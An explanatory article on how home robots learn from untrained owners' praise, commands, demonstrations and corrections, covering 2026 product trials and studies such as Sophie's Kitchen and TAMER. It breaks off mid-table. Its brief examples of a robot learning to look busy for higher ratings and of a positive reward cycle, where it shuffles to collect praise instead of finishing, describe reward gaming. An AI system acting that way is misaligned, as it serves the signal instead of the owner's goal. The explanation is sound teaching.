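# How home robots learn from untrained people, and why those people give inconsistent instructions

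## Home robots and the ways people teach them

A home robot is a machine that does physical chores in a household, such as picking up toys, folding laundry or wiping a table. Some home robots can learn from the people around them. Most of those people are untrained users, who teach or command the robot without training in robotics or machine learning. They praise it, complain, give orders, show it how to do something, or push its arm aside. The robot has to work out how to behave from these signals, which often conflict.

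Suppose an owner tells her robot to tidy the living room. The robot moves a magazine from the sofa to the rack, and she scolds it because she was still reading. Three days later it does the same with another magazine, and she says "good" because she had finished that one. Her responses are consistent, but the robot's cameras gave it no sign of whether she had finished, so its records show the same act scolded once and praised once. Tidying is a realistic example, since Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a page from a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ranks it near the top of the jobs people would give a home robot. The job is hard even without a critical owner because objects lie anywhere, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape when the robot handles them.

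### State, action, policy and reward

A robot's state is its situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, where the magazine lies and who is on the sofa. The robot observes only the part of the state that its cameras and other sensors pick up. An action is whatever the robot does next, from sending a motor command to one joint to putting the magazine in the rack. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the robot uses to choose an action in each situation. The reward function gives behaviour a numerical score, which a learning robot tries to maximise over time.

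In symbols, a reward function r gives a number r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the robot maximises the whole sum, it can pay to do something worthless in itself. If each toy in the basket earns a point, moving a chair earns nothing, but it may open the way to five toys.

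Nobody knows how to write down r for a living room that a particular family would call tidy. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that defining a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the task itself. The usual solution is to have the robot estimate the reward function from human feedback and then train its policy against the estimate. Mistakes in the feedback can therefore end up in the estimate, and the policy will be trained to follow them too. With one scolding (−1) and one "good" (+1) for the magazine, the simplest estimate is zero, so the robot becomes indifferent to an act that its owner has clear views about. Metz and colleagues add in a footnote that a true reward function may not exist at all where people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. That possibility is awkward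 for the field, because most methods assume that the feedback reflects a fixed goal.

### Five kinds of signal

In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues sort the signals people give robots into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. They treat natural language separately, since a sentence can serve the same purpose as any of the others. In a home, where people mostly talk, it makes sense to count the spoken command as a separate signal.

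**Evaluative feedback** is praise or criticism of something the robot did, given through a button press, a rating or a word such as "good". It takes very little effort, and users can give it even if they can't do the chore themselves. The robot learns that something it did recently was better or worse, but not what it should have done instead. It also has to work out which earlier action the feedback refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. Baraka and colleagues list three ways that learning methods interpret feedback: as a reward, as a target for the robot to match, or as a measure of how much better the action was than the robot's current policy. The same "good" can therefore change a robot's behavior in different ways, depending on which interpretation an engineer chose before the robot reached the house.

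A **preference comparison** requires less precision from the user, who sees two behaviours, such as two ways of arranging the cushions, and picks the better one. Most people can do this even if they cannot explain or score their taste. However, a single choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so the robot needs many of them. It also does not learn how much better the chosen behaviour was, or whether either was acceptable. Baraka and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer walk. The wearer has trouble comparing two gaits if both are bad. Comparisons also work poorly when goals compete, as when one behaviour is quick and the other quiet.

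A person gives a **command** before the robot acts, and can use it to request something the robot has never done. "Tidy the living room" gives a goal but leaves out details such as where each object belongs, what counts as rubbish, and when to stop. The robot must also connect the words to the things its cameras show, which researchers call language grounding. One method that Baraka and colleagues describe gives each of the robot's skills two scores, neither of which accounts for the family's habits. A language model estimates how well the skill fits the instruction, and a value function, which estimates future reward from the present state, indicates how well the skill is likely to work.

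In a **demonstration**, the user shows the robot the behaviour she wants by guiding its arm, operating it by remote control or doing the task herself. The first two methods give the robot a sequence of state-action pairs. Two minutes of guidance, sampled ten times a second, produce 1,200 pairs, far more than praise could supply in that time. If she does the task herself, the robot has only images and must work out which of its own movements would have the same effect. A demonstration covers only the situations that arise during it. It also requires a teacher who can do the task, so it is poorly suited to an owner who bought the robot because she can no longer bend down.

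A **correction** changes what the robot is doing through touch, remote control or words. For example, a user might catch the robot's wrist as it reaches for a magazine, or say "not that one". A correction is quicker than a full demonstration and addresses the exact point where the behaviour went wrong, but the user has to notice the error and convey what is wrong. The robot still has to infer whether the correction applies to this magazine, all magazines, or everything within reach of a seated person.

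### Wrong signals and missing signals

Any of these signals can be mistaken, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose an owner rates each tidying session out of ten, and her ratings miss her real opinion by about two points, as often too high as too low. These errors are random, so averaging reduces them. If they are independent of each other, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, to about one point after four ratings and 0.2 after a hundred. Now suppose she adds two points whenever the robot looks busy. This error is systematic, meaning it recurs in the same direction. Averaging a hundred ratings doesn't remove it, and a robot that maximises her ratings will learn to look busy.

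Sparse feedback is a separate problem from inconsistent feedback. An owner may comment on only three of the two hundred actions in a tidying session. Those comments can be entirely consistent, while an owner who comments often can contradict herself. Feedback is inconsistent when signals disagree about the same action in what the robot registers as the same situation. Baraka and colleagues mention two ordinary causes: different people judge similar actions differently, and one person judges differently when her attention wanders. A third, as with the magazine, is a difference in the room that the robot could not detect. Inconsistency is harder to correct when feedback is sparse, because averaging needs many signals about the same action. If the robot has only two and they disagree, it cannot tell whether the owner misspoke or was following a sensible rule with an exception it cannot detect.

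### Who teaches home robots in late 2026

In the products and trials of 2026, the people who live with home robots mostly do not teach them, although the discussion so far assumes that they do. The market is also still small. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in its 2026 review of robot capabilities that companies had not yet deployed robots commercially for most household tasks, whereas robots that navigate already deliver food in several cities.

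The company Figure has published the most detailed data. Its Helix networks turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, and roboticists call such networks vision-language-action models. On 17 September 2026, Figure published results for the newest version, Helix 2.5. The network first learned from Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The people in the videos don't need any contact with a robot. Леви's Kommersant column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* reports Figure's claims that more than 86,000 people take part each week, filming with a phone app and wearable cameras, and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure then trained the network for three chores with data from places other than the test homes. Figure says that in its earlier *Project Go-Big*, a Helix network learned to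 steer a humanoid robot through rooms from human video alone.

The robot was tested in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that it had never entered. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute for each; fold towels so that the four corners met to within an inch; or make a bed with the pillows and both duvet corners in its top third. A trial counted as a failure if the robot only partly finished the chore or a person stepped in for safety. Figure also trained a second network with the same design and chore data but without Index. The network with Index succeeded in 56% of trials and the one without it in 9%. Kommersant's column reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for the network with Index and a success rate of 8.3% for the other.

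Because the two networks differed only in pretraining, the comparison is good evidence that video of strangers helps a robot in an unfamiliar house. The absolute success rates deserve more caution, because they are company figures without independent peer review, as Gulf News notes. Helix 2.5 is also not on sale, and with a 56% success rate, it failed at more than two chores in five. The company scored the robot against its own idea of a tidy room. An owner who wants the soft toys on the bed and only the bricks in the basket would still have to say so, and the test did not measure whether the robot could learn that from her. Metz and colleagues use a very similar running example, in which a pretrained household robot must still learn where its new owners keep things and which behaviours they dislike. It is not yet known whether better pretraining will make such teaching unnecessary.

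The American company 1X sells its humanoid robot, NEO, to households. Market Business News lists the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with first US deliveries in 2026. It says NEO comes with "basic autonomy" and that owners can schedule remote expert supervision for harder chores. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a 2025 test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how the supervision works. The owner books a session and admits the expert by voice or phone. A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset then moves the robot through the chore, and the session also helps train the model that runs NEO. These sessions are remote-control demonstrations given by a paid stranger. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with an app and a headset, though people who bought it to avoid chores may not want to. Bernt Børnich,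 who runs 1X, speaks of a social contract under which early buyers supply data from their homes. The company says that sharing is optional.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells robot cleaning by the visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported a trial open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. By November the price was $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report. For beds and laundry, a human operator performs the motions, sensors transmit them, and the robot copies them. The company uses data from the cleanings to train later models. Cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told the magazine that the robot can already vacuum and mop without help, and that Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings.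 The customer's part is to book the visit. The reporter's second cleaning left taps dripping. Gatsby, a rival in the same city, told Fox News that its robots do routine work autonomously and that remote operators can take over harder tasks (*Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment*).

Chinese companies send more staff into homes with their robots. X Square Robot's service in Shenzhen costs 149 yuan for three hours and includes a professional cleaner as well as the robot. iDNES.cz's *Roboti se trénují na domácí práce. Podívejte se, co už dovedou*, which draws on Reuters, says that the company trained its model on data from more than a hundred homes and that an employee intervenes remotely when the robot fails. In The Straits Times' *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, a reporter who booked the Quanta X1 Pro also had an engineer in her flat. The robot threw out a sweet wrapper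 and a folded leaflet on its own judgement and kept an empty medicine box. When she set out a cloth and a bottle of detergent to see whether it would wipe the table, it made wiping motions, moved the bottle aside and left the crumbs. An owner would want to teach a robot their preferences about things like leaflets and detergent, but this robot had little information about hers.

GigaAI's SeeLight S1, a two-armed robot on wheels, sounds most like a robot that learns at home. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported in June that the first 100 robots had entered household testing. Zhu Zheng of GigaAI said in the article that the robot keeps learning through real-world use. But the breakfast and laundry tasks it describes took place in a model apartment in Wuhan, after nearly a month of training on site. According to Fast Company's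 *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*, the first 100 units were to go to employees' homes, and a robotics firm's staff are probably not representative of untrained users. Zhu said that trials in other households, including some with children and elderly residents, would open in the third quarter.

The companies have given the press totals for video, homes and cleanings, but not counts of what owners taught. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate exactly what share of the data comes from owners, but the difference in scale is clear. At 35 minutes a second, Index would grow by about 50,000 hours a day, while an owner who instructed her robot for ten minutes every day would provide about 60 hours a year. She can teach it facts that strangers' videos cannot, such as which drawer the batteries go in, but robots so far make little use of such instruction. Baraka and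 colleagues wrote in 2025 that people could not yet teach robots as flexibly and naturally as they train pets or children, and worried that enthusiasm for huge ready-made datasets was crowding out research on the problem.

Remote operation can also give owners a false idea of what a robot can do. Smartmania reports that the rings at NEO's ears glow in a different colour while a 1X expert is connected. An owner who overlooks the rings may praise the robot for folding a shirt when an employee in a headset was controlling it, and come to believe that the robot can fold shirts by itself. Researchers use the term "mental model mismatch" for the difference between such beliefs and how the robot works. The mismatch affects what the owner tells the robot afterwards.

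## How a wrong picture of the robot changes what people tell it

An owner who wants to teach her robot has to guess how it will use what she says. She explains if she thinks it understands sentences, and praises and scolds if she thinks it responds to tone of voice, as a dog does. Most owners don't know how the robot learns, so they borrow a mental model from something that seems similar, such as a child, a pet or the voice assistant in the kitchen. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), which introduces a score for the mismatch, notes that people tend to project their own experience onto such systems.

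The owner uses her borrowed model to predict how the robot will react to each thing she might say, and says whatever she expects to work best. She takes the robot's response as evidence about how it learns, and revises the model if the response surprises her. When the same situation comes up again, she may therefore send a different signal even though she still wants the same thing.

The signal f depends on both her goal g and her current mental model m, so f = h(g, m). The robot has to work out g from f. If its learning method treats m as constant, every change in m looks like either a change of goal or a random error. The robot then counts a "good" from March and a "good" from April towards the same total, though she meant different things by them.

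### One rule about a rug

An invented owner always wants her robot to keep off the rug. The robot carries toys to a basket on the far side of the room. As in the magazine example, the robot scores each of her comments as +1 or −1, counts silence as 0, and averages the scores for each action.

In the first week she thinks of the robot as a puppy. The robot has been rolling across the middle of the rug, and one day it only clips a corner. People train puppies by rewarding small improvements, so she says "good". After she does this ten times, the average feedback for clipping the corner reaches +1, and the robot settles on that route.

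Because the robot's steady new route avoids the middle of the rug, she thinks it now knows about the rug. In the second week she treats the robot like a child who knows the rule and is bending it, and says "no" ten times to the route she praised a week earlier. The average of her feedback on that route falls to zero. Crossing the middle also stands at zero because she has never commented on it, so the robot starts doing that again too.

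By the third week she has concluded that the robot ignores both praise and scolding. Her voice assistant also ignores comments and acts only on commands, so she just says "keep off the rug" each morning. The robot applies the command to one trip, then clips the corner of the rug on the next nine while she says nothing. It records a zero for each of those nine trips, and the average does not change.

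Given what she wanted, she should have scored every clipped corner −1. Her errors within each week were systematic, so more feedback of the same kind would not have helped. The final average depends on how long she happened to hold each belief. Thirty rounds of praise followed by ten scoldings, for example, would have left the corner route at +0.5. Her praise in the first week was policy-dependent feedback, meaning she judged the action against how the robot had been behaving and not against a fixed standard. An engineer who read the log would probably conclude instead that she was careless or had changed her mind.

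### What people see in a learning robot

People form detailed beliefs about learning machines, even after a few minutes of video. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked nine people to think aloud while they watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The agent used a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for each action in each state and adjusts the numbers after every step. The viewers described the agent more like a person. One said that it had memorised which tiles to avoid, and another said that the agent "thinks whether he can take the third" row. A viewer also inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward function contained nothing about safety.

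Of the 264 statements the researchers collected, 50 were about how the agent made decisions and 36 were about what it knew. Only 18 were about how it updated what it had learned, which a teacher most needs to get right. There were only nine viewers, and five were students who had already encountered reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), so not all of them were untrained users.

The set-up may also have encouraged human-like descriptions. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that the agent appeared on screen as an elf and that one question asked what was going on in its "brain". For a larger online survey of 34 people, they replaced the elf with a cone-shaped robot, but they also changed the tasks and questions, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the elf mattered. The new questions still asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, which invites people to assume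 it has some.

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) separately analyses the same 34 people's answers to a question about teaching. Each person watched six videos showing early, middle and late stages of training. In three, a cleaning robot learned to collect dirt without breaking vases, and in the other three, a robot arm learned to push a box of medication across a table towards a patient. After each video, the researchers asked how the person would help the robot learn the task better. They sorted the 204 answers using a scheme called TOSS, which stands for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies.

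A trigger is the behaviour that makes someone want to step in. People judged it in three ways at once: whether it was a pattern or a one-off, whether it showed progress, and whether it was correct. One participant compared the robot with its own past, noting that the arm's aim "has improved a lot". Another compared it with the task, complaining that it "fails to even touch the box". These two standards can conflict. A robot that used to cross the whole rug and now clips only the corner has improved, but it is still making a mistake. An owner with only a "good" button and a "bad" button has to combine all of these judgements into one press, which doesn't show which one decided it.

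Hilpert and colleagues also found that people did not always want to give feedback. Some acted as coaches, who watch the robot and guide it as it goes. Others thought like engineers and proposed a new sensor, a better gripper or different software. Others acted as task designers, and would have removed some of the vases or fixed the medication in one place. In a home, the owner can do the same by rolling up the rug. The robot then makes a series of trips without touching the rug, but its records don't show that the owner solved the problem for it.

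Many participants wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the furniture stood or what the goal was. The researchers take this to mean that people assume the robot has an internal picture of the world that it can add such facts to, but the simulated cleaning robot had only its table of numbers. Participants also chose to say nothing for different reasons: some thought the robot had mastered the task, some wanted it to explore on its own, and at least one had run out of ideas.

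These are statements about what people would do, since the participants watched videos and could not intervene. They never saw a robot ignore their advice and never had to change their approach. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design to see how people prefer to teach before they have to adapt to a robot's quirks. The participants had also read a short introduction to robot learning, which may have shaped their answers. One investigator did the main coding, although senior colleagues spent 30 hours reviewing the categories and 26 people checked them in a workshop. TOSS is therefore better evidence of the range of what people might try than of how often owners would try each thing.

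### Gaze, copying and mistakes

Once teaching begins, the robot's behaviour gives the owner new evidence, some of it misleading. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, tested this in a laboratory with 59 adults who had little or no experience of robots. Each person sat opposite a full-size humanoid and showed it eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge or hanging up a telephone. The robot then reproduced the path of the movement for half of the actions, and for the other half it moved the object in a straight line to the final position.

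People demonstrated an action 1.56 times on average when the robot reproduced the path, and 2.64 times when it reproduced only the end position. They repeated themselves most for actions like wiping, where only the movement matters. The extra demonstrations could not have helped, because the robot was not learning and always copied a given action in the same way.

The researchers also varied where the robot looked. For some participants, its gaze followed the object or moved ahead to where the object would end up. For others, it shifted at random between relevant places, and for the rest it stayed fixed. People moved the object at 0.24 metres per second and took 9.0 seconds per demonstration when the robot's gaze followed the object, compared with 0.32 metres per second and 6.7 seconds when its gaze stayed fixed.

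It is doubtful that people slowed down because the robot seemed to understand. The random gaze gave no sign of understanding, yet its effect on speed and duration did not differ significantly from that of the attentive gaze. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that any moving gaze may open a channel of communication. All the participants faced the same humanoid, so the experiment cannot show what a face or a human-like voice adds. A robot that chats fluently may well lead its owner to expect that it can follow an explanation, but testing that would require robots that differ only in speech.

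*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) found similar behaviour in a review of 20 papers. It compared how often each robot updated what it had learned with how often it appeared to. People exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing even for robots that did not learn at all. No robot in the 20 papers learned at every moment, though one appeared to. The review was not systematic, and that robot was the humanoid with the moving gaze, so the review does not independently confirm the 2014 result.

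A delay between updates can mislead owners about whether a home robot learns from what they tell it. Suppose a company collects recordings from homes and sends out a retrained network a month later. An owner who scolds the robot on Monday and sees no change on Tuesday may decide that scolding is useless, even though the robot may learn from her complaint when the update arrives.

Robots' mistakes also change how people teach. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which 62 people watched six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two videos, the robot added an ingredient correctly. In the others, it tipped dishwasher pods into the bowl, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes or spilled the onion. After each video, participants gave feedback and marked the part of the video it referred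 to. Thirty-two participants had to choose between rating the robot "good" or "bad" and giving a movement instruction such as "move to left". The other 30 typed whatever they liked.

The participants who had to choose tended to rate successes and give instructions after errors. They also marked shorter stretches of video after errors and spent longer on their feedback. Those who typed wrote more after errors and also marked shorter stretches, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.043), and they took no longer than after successes. So a robot may receive less detailed feedback as it improves. A learning method that applies every comment to the same number of seconds will also apply many of them to too much or too little of the robot's behavior, because people have longer stretches in mind when they praise than when they complain.

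The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants rated this error the worst of the four, yet they used the plain "bad" rating more often for it than for the other three. One explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Others saw a movement problem and directed the arm to the right cup. The same mistake therefore produced different signals, depending on what people thought the robot had failed to understand. Some participants who typed their feedback offered encouragement instead. After the arm missed the tomatoes, one told it "you'll get it next time". A robot that scored only the tone of that sentence would count it as praise for the failed grip.

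Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to teaching in person, where the robot changes as people teach it. The robot in the recordings never changed, so participants could not find out whether their diagnosis was right.

### Do beliefs cause the change in teaching?

In the experiments with gaze, copying and salad, changing the robot's behaviour changed how people taught it. The experiments did not test whether people taught differently because their beliefs about the robot had changed. A person might slow down when the robot's gaze moves out of habit, without believing anything in particular about the robot. Everyone in the TOSS survey watched the same videos, so the survey describes how people think about teaching but cannot show that a different belief would have led to different teaching. A proper test has to change what people believe about the robot, check that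 the belief has changed, and keep the task the same.

A separate team at Berkeley came closest. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) recruited 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants chose which objects to demonstrate and tried to use as few as possible.

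The character kept a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. After every example it updated them by the rule

b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

where θ stands for one candidate, b(θ) for its probability before the example, and p(a | s, θ) for how likely a competent teacher with that goal would be to put the object there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the character starts with a probability of 0.9 on "always use the closest bin" and 0.1 on the correct pair of rules. An inner-ring example fits both equally well, so it changes nothing. An outer-ring example might have a likelihood of 0.05 under the wrong candidate and 0.9 under the right one. A single such example raises the right candidate to 0.67, and another raises it to 0.97. A teacher who knows what the character expects will therefore choose outer-ring objects, and one who doesn't may waste her effort on examples that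 it already gets right.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of three versions of the character. One began with no preference between candidates, one began with a strong preference for the closest bin, and one lacked a feature it needed, so it could never learn the whole task. In the formula, the right candidate started at zero for the third version, and no number of examples could raise it. Each participant taught twice. In the first round, the character gave no sign of what it had learned. In the second, before each object went in, it moved towards the bin it expected and said it thought the object belonged there.

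To measure beliefs, the researchers asked people how well the character understood each rule, converted the answer to a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the character's actual performance. If someone rated its understanding at 0.8 and its performance was 0.5, the result was +0.3, an overestimate. A negative result meant an underestimate. The table shows what changed when the character revealed its predictions.

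| Version of the character | Error in people's estimates | Outer-ring examples | Character's final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | Smaller for both rules | No increase reported | No difference |
| Preferred the closest bin | No significant reduction reported | More | Better |
| Lacked a needed feature | Smaller for the outer-ring rule | More | Worse |

The predictions gave people useful information, and many changed their teaching. But the measured estimates did not improve in the row where the character learned better. This may be because people were asked how well the character had done by the end, which a teacher can judge correctly without having known at the start which rule the character needed to see. Even so, the figures do not show a more accurate belief leading to better teaching in the same group of people.

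Another weakness is that the round with predictions always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Huang and colleagues chose this order because anyone who saw the predictions first would have carried what they learned into the round without them. They also gave everyone a practice task and a quiz on the rules. Practice cannot easily explain why the number of examples rose significantly only for the character that lacked a feature, since nobody could see in the first round that this character was different.

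They then tried the idea with 17 students and a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nobody told the students what the head movement meant. Nine worked it out, and in the second round they gave more outer-ring examples and the robot learned better. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and neither their teaching nor the robot's learning improved significantly. This fits the idea that beliefs matter, because both groups saw the same kind of movement but understood it differently. But the groups weren't assigned at random, and the students who worked out the gaze may also have learned most from practice.

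*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) describes a more direct way to change people's picture of a robot. A robot arm altered people's remote-control inputs to teach them how it moved, at first exaggerating its tendency to drift. But the participants were learning to steer the arm, not teaching it. A better test for home robots would give two groups the same robot but different accounts of how it learns, then compare what they say when it clips the corner of a rug.

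The character that could not learn the outer-ring rule is the most worrying case for a home. Seeing its wrong predictions led the online participants to give more examples and to keep teaching the impossible rule until they realised that the character could not learn it. It ended up performing worse than it did without the predictions, probably because it fitted the extra examples using the features it had. In the researchers' earlier computer simulations, idealised teachers who saw no predictions overestimated what such a learner could do. An owner whose robot cannot distinguish the rug from the floor may likewise correct it more and more often for something it cannot learn.

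## What people mean by praise and criticism

Even if a robot can perceive what its owner is praising, and the owner says "good" at the right moment, the robot's learning method still has to turn that word into a number and use it to change the robot's behavior. The simplest approach treats the number as reward and adds it to any reward the robot gets for the chore itself. Engineers can then use standard reinforcement learning, with a person in place of a scoring program. This only works if people, like a scoring program, respond to what has just happened and apply the same standard every time.

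### Teaching Sophie to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption with a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen people trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake from flour and eggs with a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs straight in the oven, ended the attempt and brought a one-point penalty. Players could not give orders. They dragged the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show what the message was about. The instructions described both kinds of message as feedback. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after training.

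Sophie learned by Q-learning, the method behind the frozen-lake agent in the previous section. After each action it changed the number stored for that action by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, including the player's, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The step size α was 0.3 and γ was 0.75. Whatever the player meant, the rule credited the reward to the action Sophie had just taken.

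Seventeen of the 18 players taught Sophie the task, but they often rewarded things that Sophie had not done yet. Fifteen rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of the robot. There was nothing yet to praise, so the researchers concluded that these players meant "pick that up". Eight players directed fewer than half of their object-specific rewards at the object Sophie had used last. Suppose Sophie has just turned to face the shelf, every stored number is zero, and a player sends +1 about the bowl. The number for turning rises to 0.3, but the number for picking up the bowl stays at zero.

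Players also praised much more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have felt ignored and stopped criticising, because a Q-learning robot shows no immediate reaction to criticism. Either way, the robot could not safely treat the absence of criticism as approval.

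The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to tire and send fewer. It averaged 0.77 for the whole session. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. This pattern suits Q-learning poorly, since early rewards help it more than later ones. Many players also tried the object-specific rewards but stopped using them because they seemed to have no effect. The players were right, since the learning rule treated every reward alike. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, notes that players' strategies greatly affected how long the teaching took.

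The players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread, so not all of them were untrained users. Even people with some knowledge of the field used the slider for guidance after reading that it was for feedback.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then changed the robot to suit the players. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a companion paper with the same main title, they gave Sophie a separate channel for guidance. If a player pointed out an object before Sophie acted, Sophie chose an action that involved that object. In a second user study, this version did significantly better on several measures, needing fewer actions, failing less often and reaching its first success sooner.

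In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how praise and criticism differ. People say "good" to mean that a learner should do the same again, and "no" to mean that the last action was wrong and, often, that the learner should get out of its current situation. They therefore made Sophie undo its last action after a clear criticism wherever it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. They compared this version with the ordinary one in an online experiment with 97 non-experts. Failures during training fell from 6.9 to 4.4 on average, and the number of actions before the first success fell from 209 to 165. Total training time fell by about an eighth, though not by a statistically significant amount. The players used the same slider in both versions, so the improvement came from the change in how Sophie responded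 to criticism.

### A robot that collects praise

Feedback that is correctly timed and refers to the right action can still mislead a robot that treats it as reward. Imagine that the robot is carrying a toy to the basket. Its owner says "good" at every step towards the basket, which earns +1, and a milder "no" at every step away, which costs 0.5. The robot is now one step short. If it steps forward, it delivers the toy, earns 1 and the job is over. If it steps back and then forward again, for ever, and γ is 0.9, it earns

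−0.5 + 0.9·(1) + 0.9²·(−0.5) + 0.9³·(1) + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

A robot that maximises reward will therefore shuffle back and forth and never deliver the toy. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

The owner could break this cycle by scolding harder. If she gave −1 for a step back, each round trip would total −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and the robot would do better to finish. But she would have to repeat this calculation for every possible loop, such as circling the sofa or lifting the toy out of the basket and putting it back. People who prefer praise, as most of Sophie's players did, are especially likely to leave the robot a loop with a positive total. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research, some of it led by co-author Mark Ho, which found that treating people's feedback as reward often produces such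 cycles.

If a robot kept shuffling in front of a basket, a real owner would probably stop saying "good" after the third time, or start to complain. The same step in the same place would then get +1 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday, so the robot was wrong to treat her feedback as a fixed function of state and action.

In earlier work, Ho asked whether people use reward and punishment as reinforcement or as communication. If praise is reinforcement, each "good" adds to the robot's reward, so two are worth twice as much as one. If it is communication, "good" is a comment on what the robot did, and saying it ten times may make the message more certain but doesn't make the step ten times as valuable. The owner by the basket was communicating to the robot that forward was the right direction, and it would never have occurred to her that somebody might add up the "good"s. Sophie's players were also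 communicating when they praised an empty bowl.

### Predicting approval with TAMER

TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats feedback as a comment. It works in four steps:

1. The robot takes an action, and the person may respond with a number.
2. TAMER attaches the number to the state and action it probably refers to. If the robot makes many decisions a second, TAMER spreads the number over several recent ones.
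3. It uses all the numbers so far to fit a function H(s, a), which predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s.
4. In the next state, the robot takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

TAMER does not add up future approval, so the positive reward cycle disappears. When the robot is one step from the basket, TAMER predicts +1 for stepping forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so the robot steps forward. But somebody has to comment on the individual steps. If an owner only says "well done" when the toy is in the basket, TAMER has little feedback to learn from for the rest of the trip.

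The method can also accommodate some of what Sophie's players were trying to do. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* points out that people scold a child or a dog who is about to do something wrong, and it describes a version of TAMER that accepts comments on what the robot intends to do as well as on what it has done. The researchers implemented this version on Nexi, a humanoid robot that can make facial expressions. Such a robot can learn to avoid knocking over a vase without breaking one first, if people can see what it is about to do.

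Both versions assume that each action in each state has one correct value of H. TAMER would treat the rug owner's early praise and later scolding for the clipped corner as noisy measurements of a single opinion, and its estimate would fall somewhere between them.

### Praise for a bad dog, criticism for a good one

Before 2017, researchers had noticed that people tend to give less feedback as a learner improves. People may be judging each action against what the learner usually does, and so have less to comment on once it behaves well, or they may be tired. But Sophie's players gave more feedback over time, so the amount of feedback doesn't reliably show what standard people are using. MacGlashan and colleagues instead looked at whether some people would praise an action that others criticized, depending on what the learner had done before.

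Researchers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples of all three. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and +50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

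Each participant watched the dog make three trips. On the first two, it behaved in its usual way, which was bad, alright or good depending on the dog. On the third trip, every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that trip, when all the participants saw the same action in the same place.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean score | Median score |
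|---|---|---|
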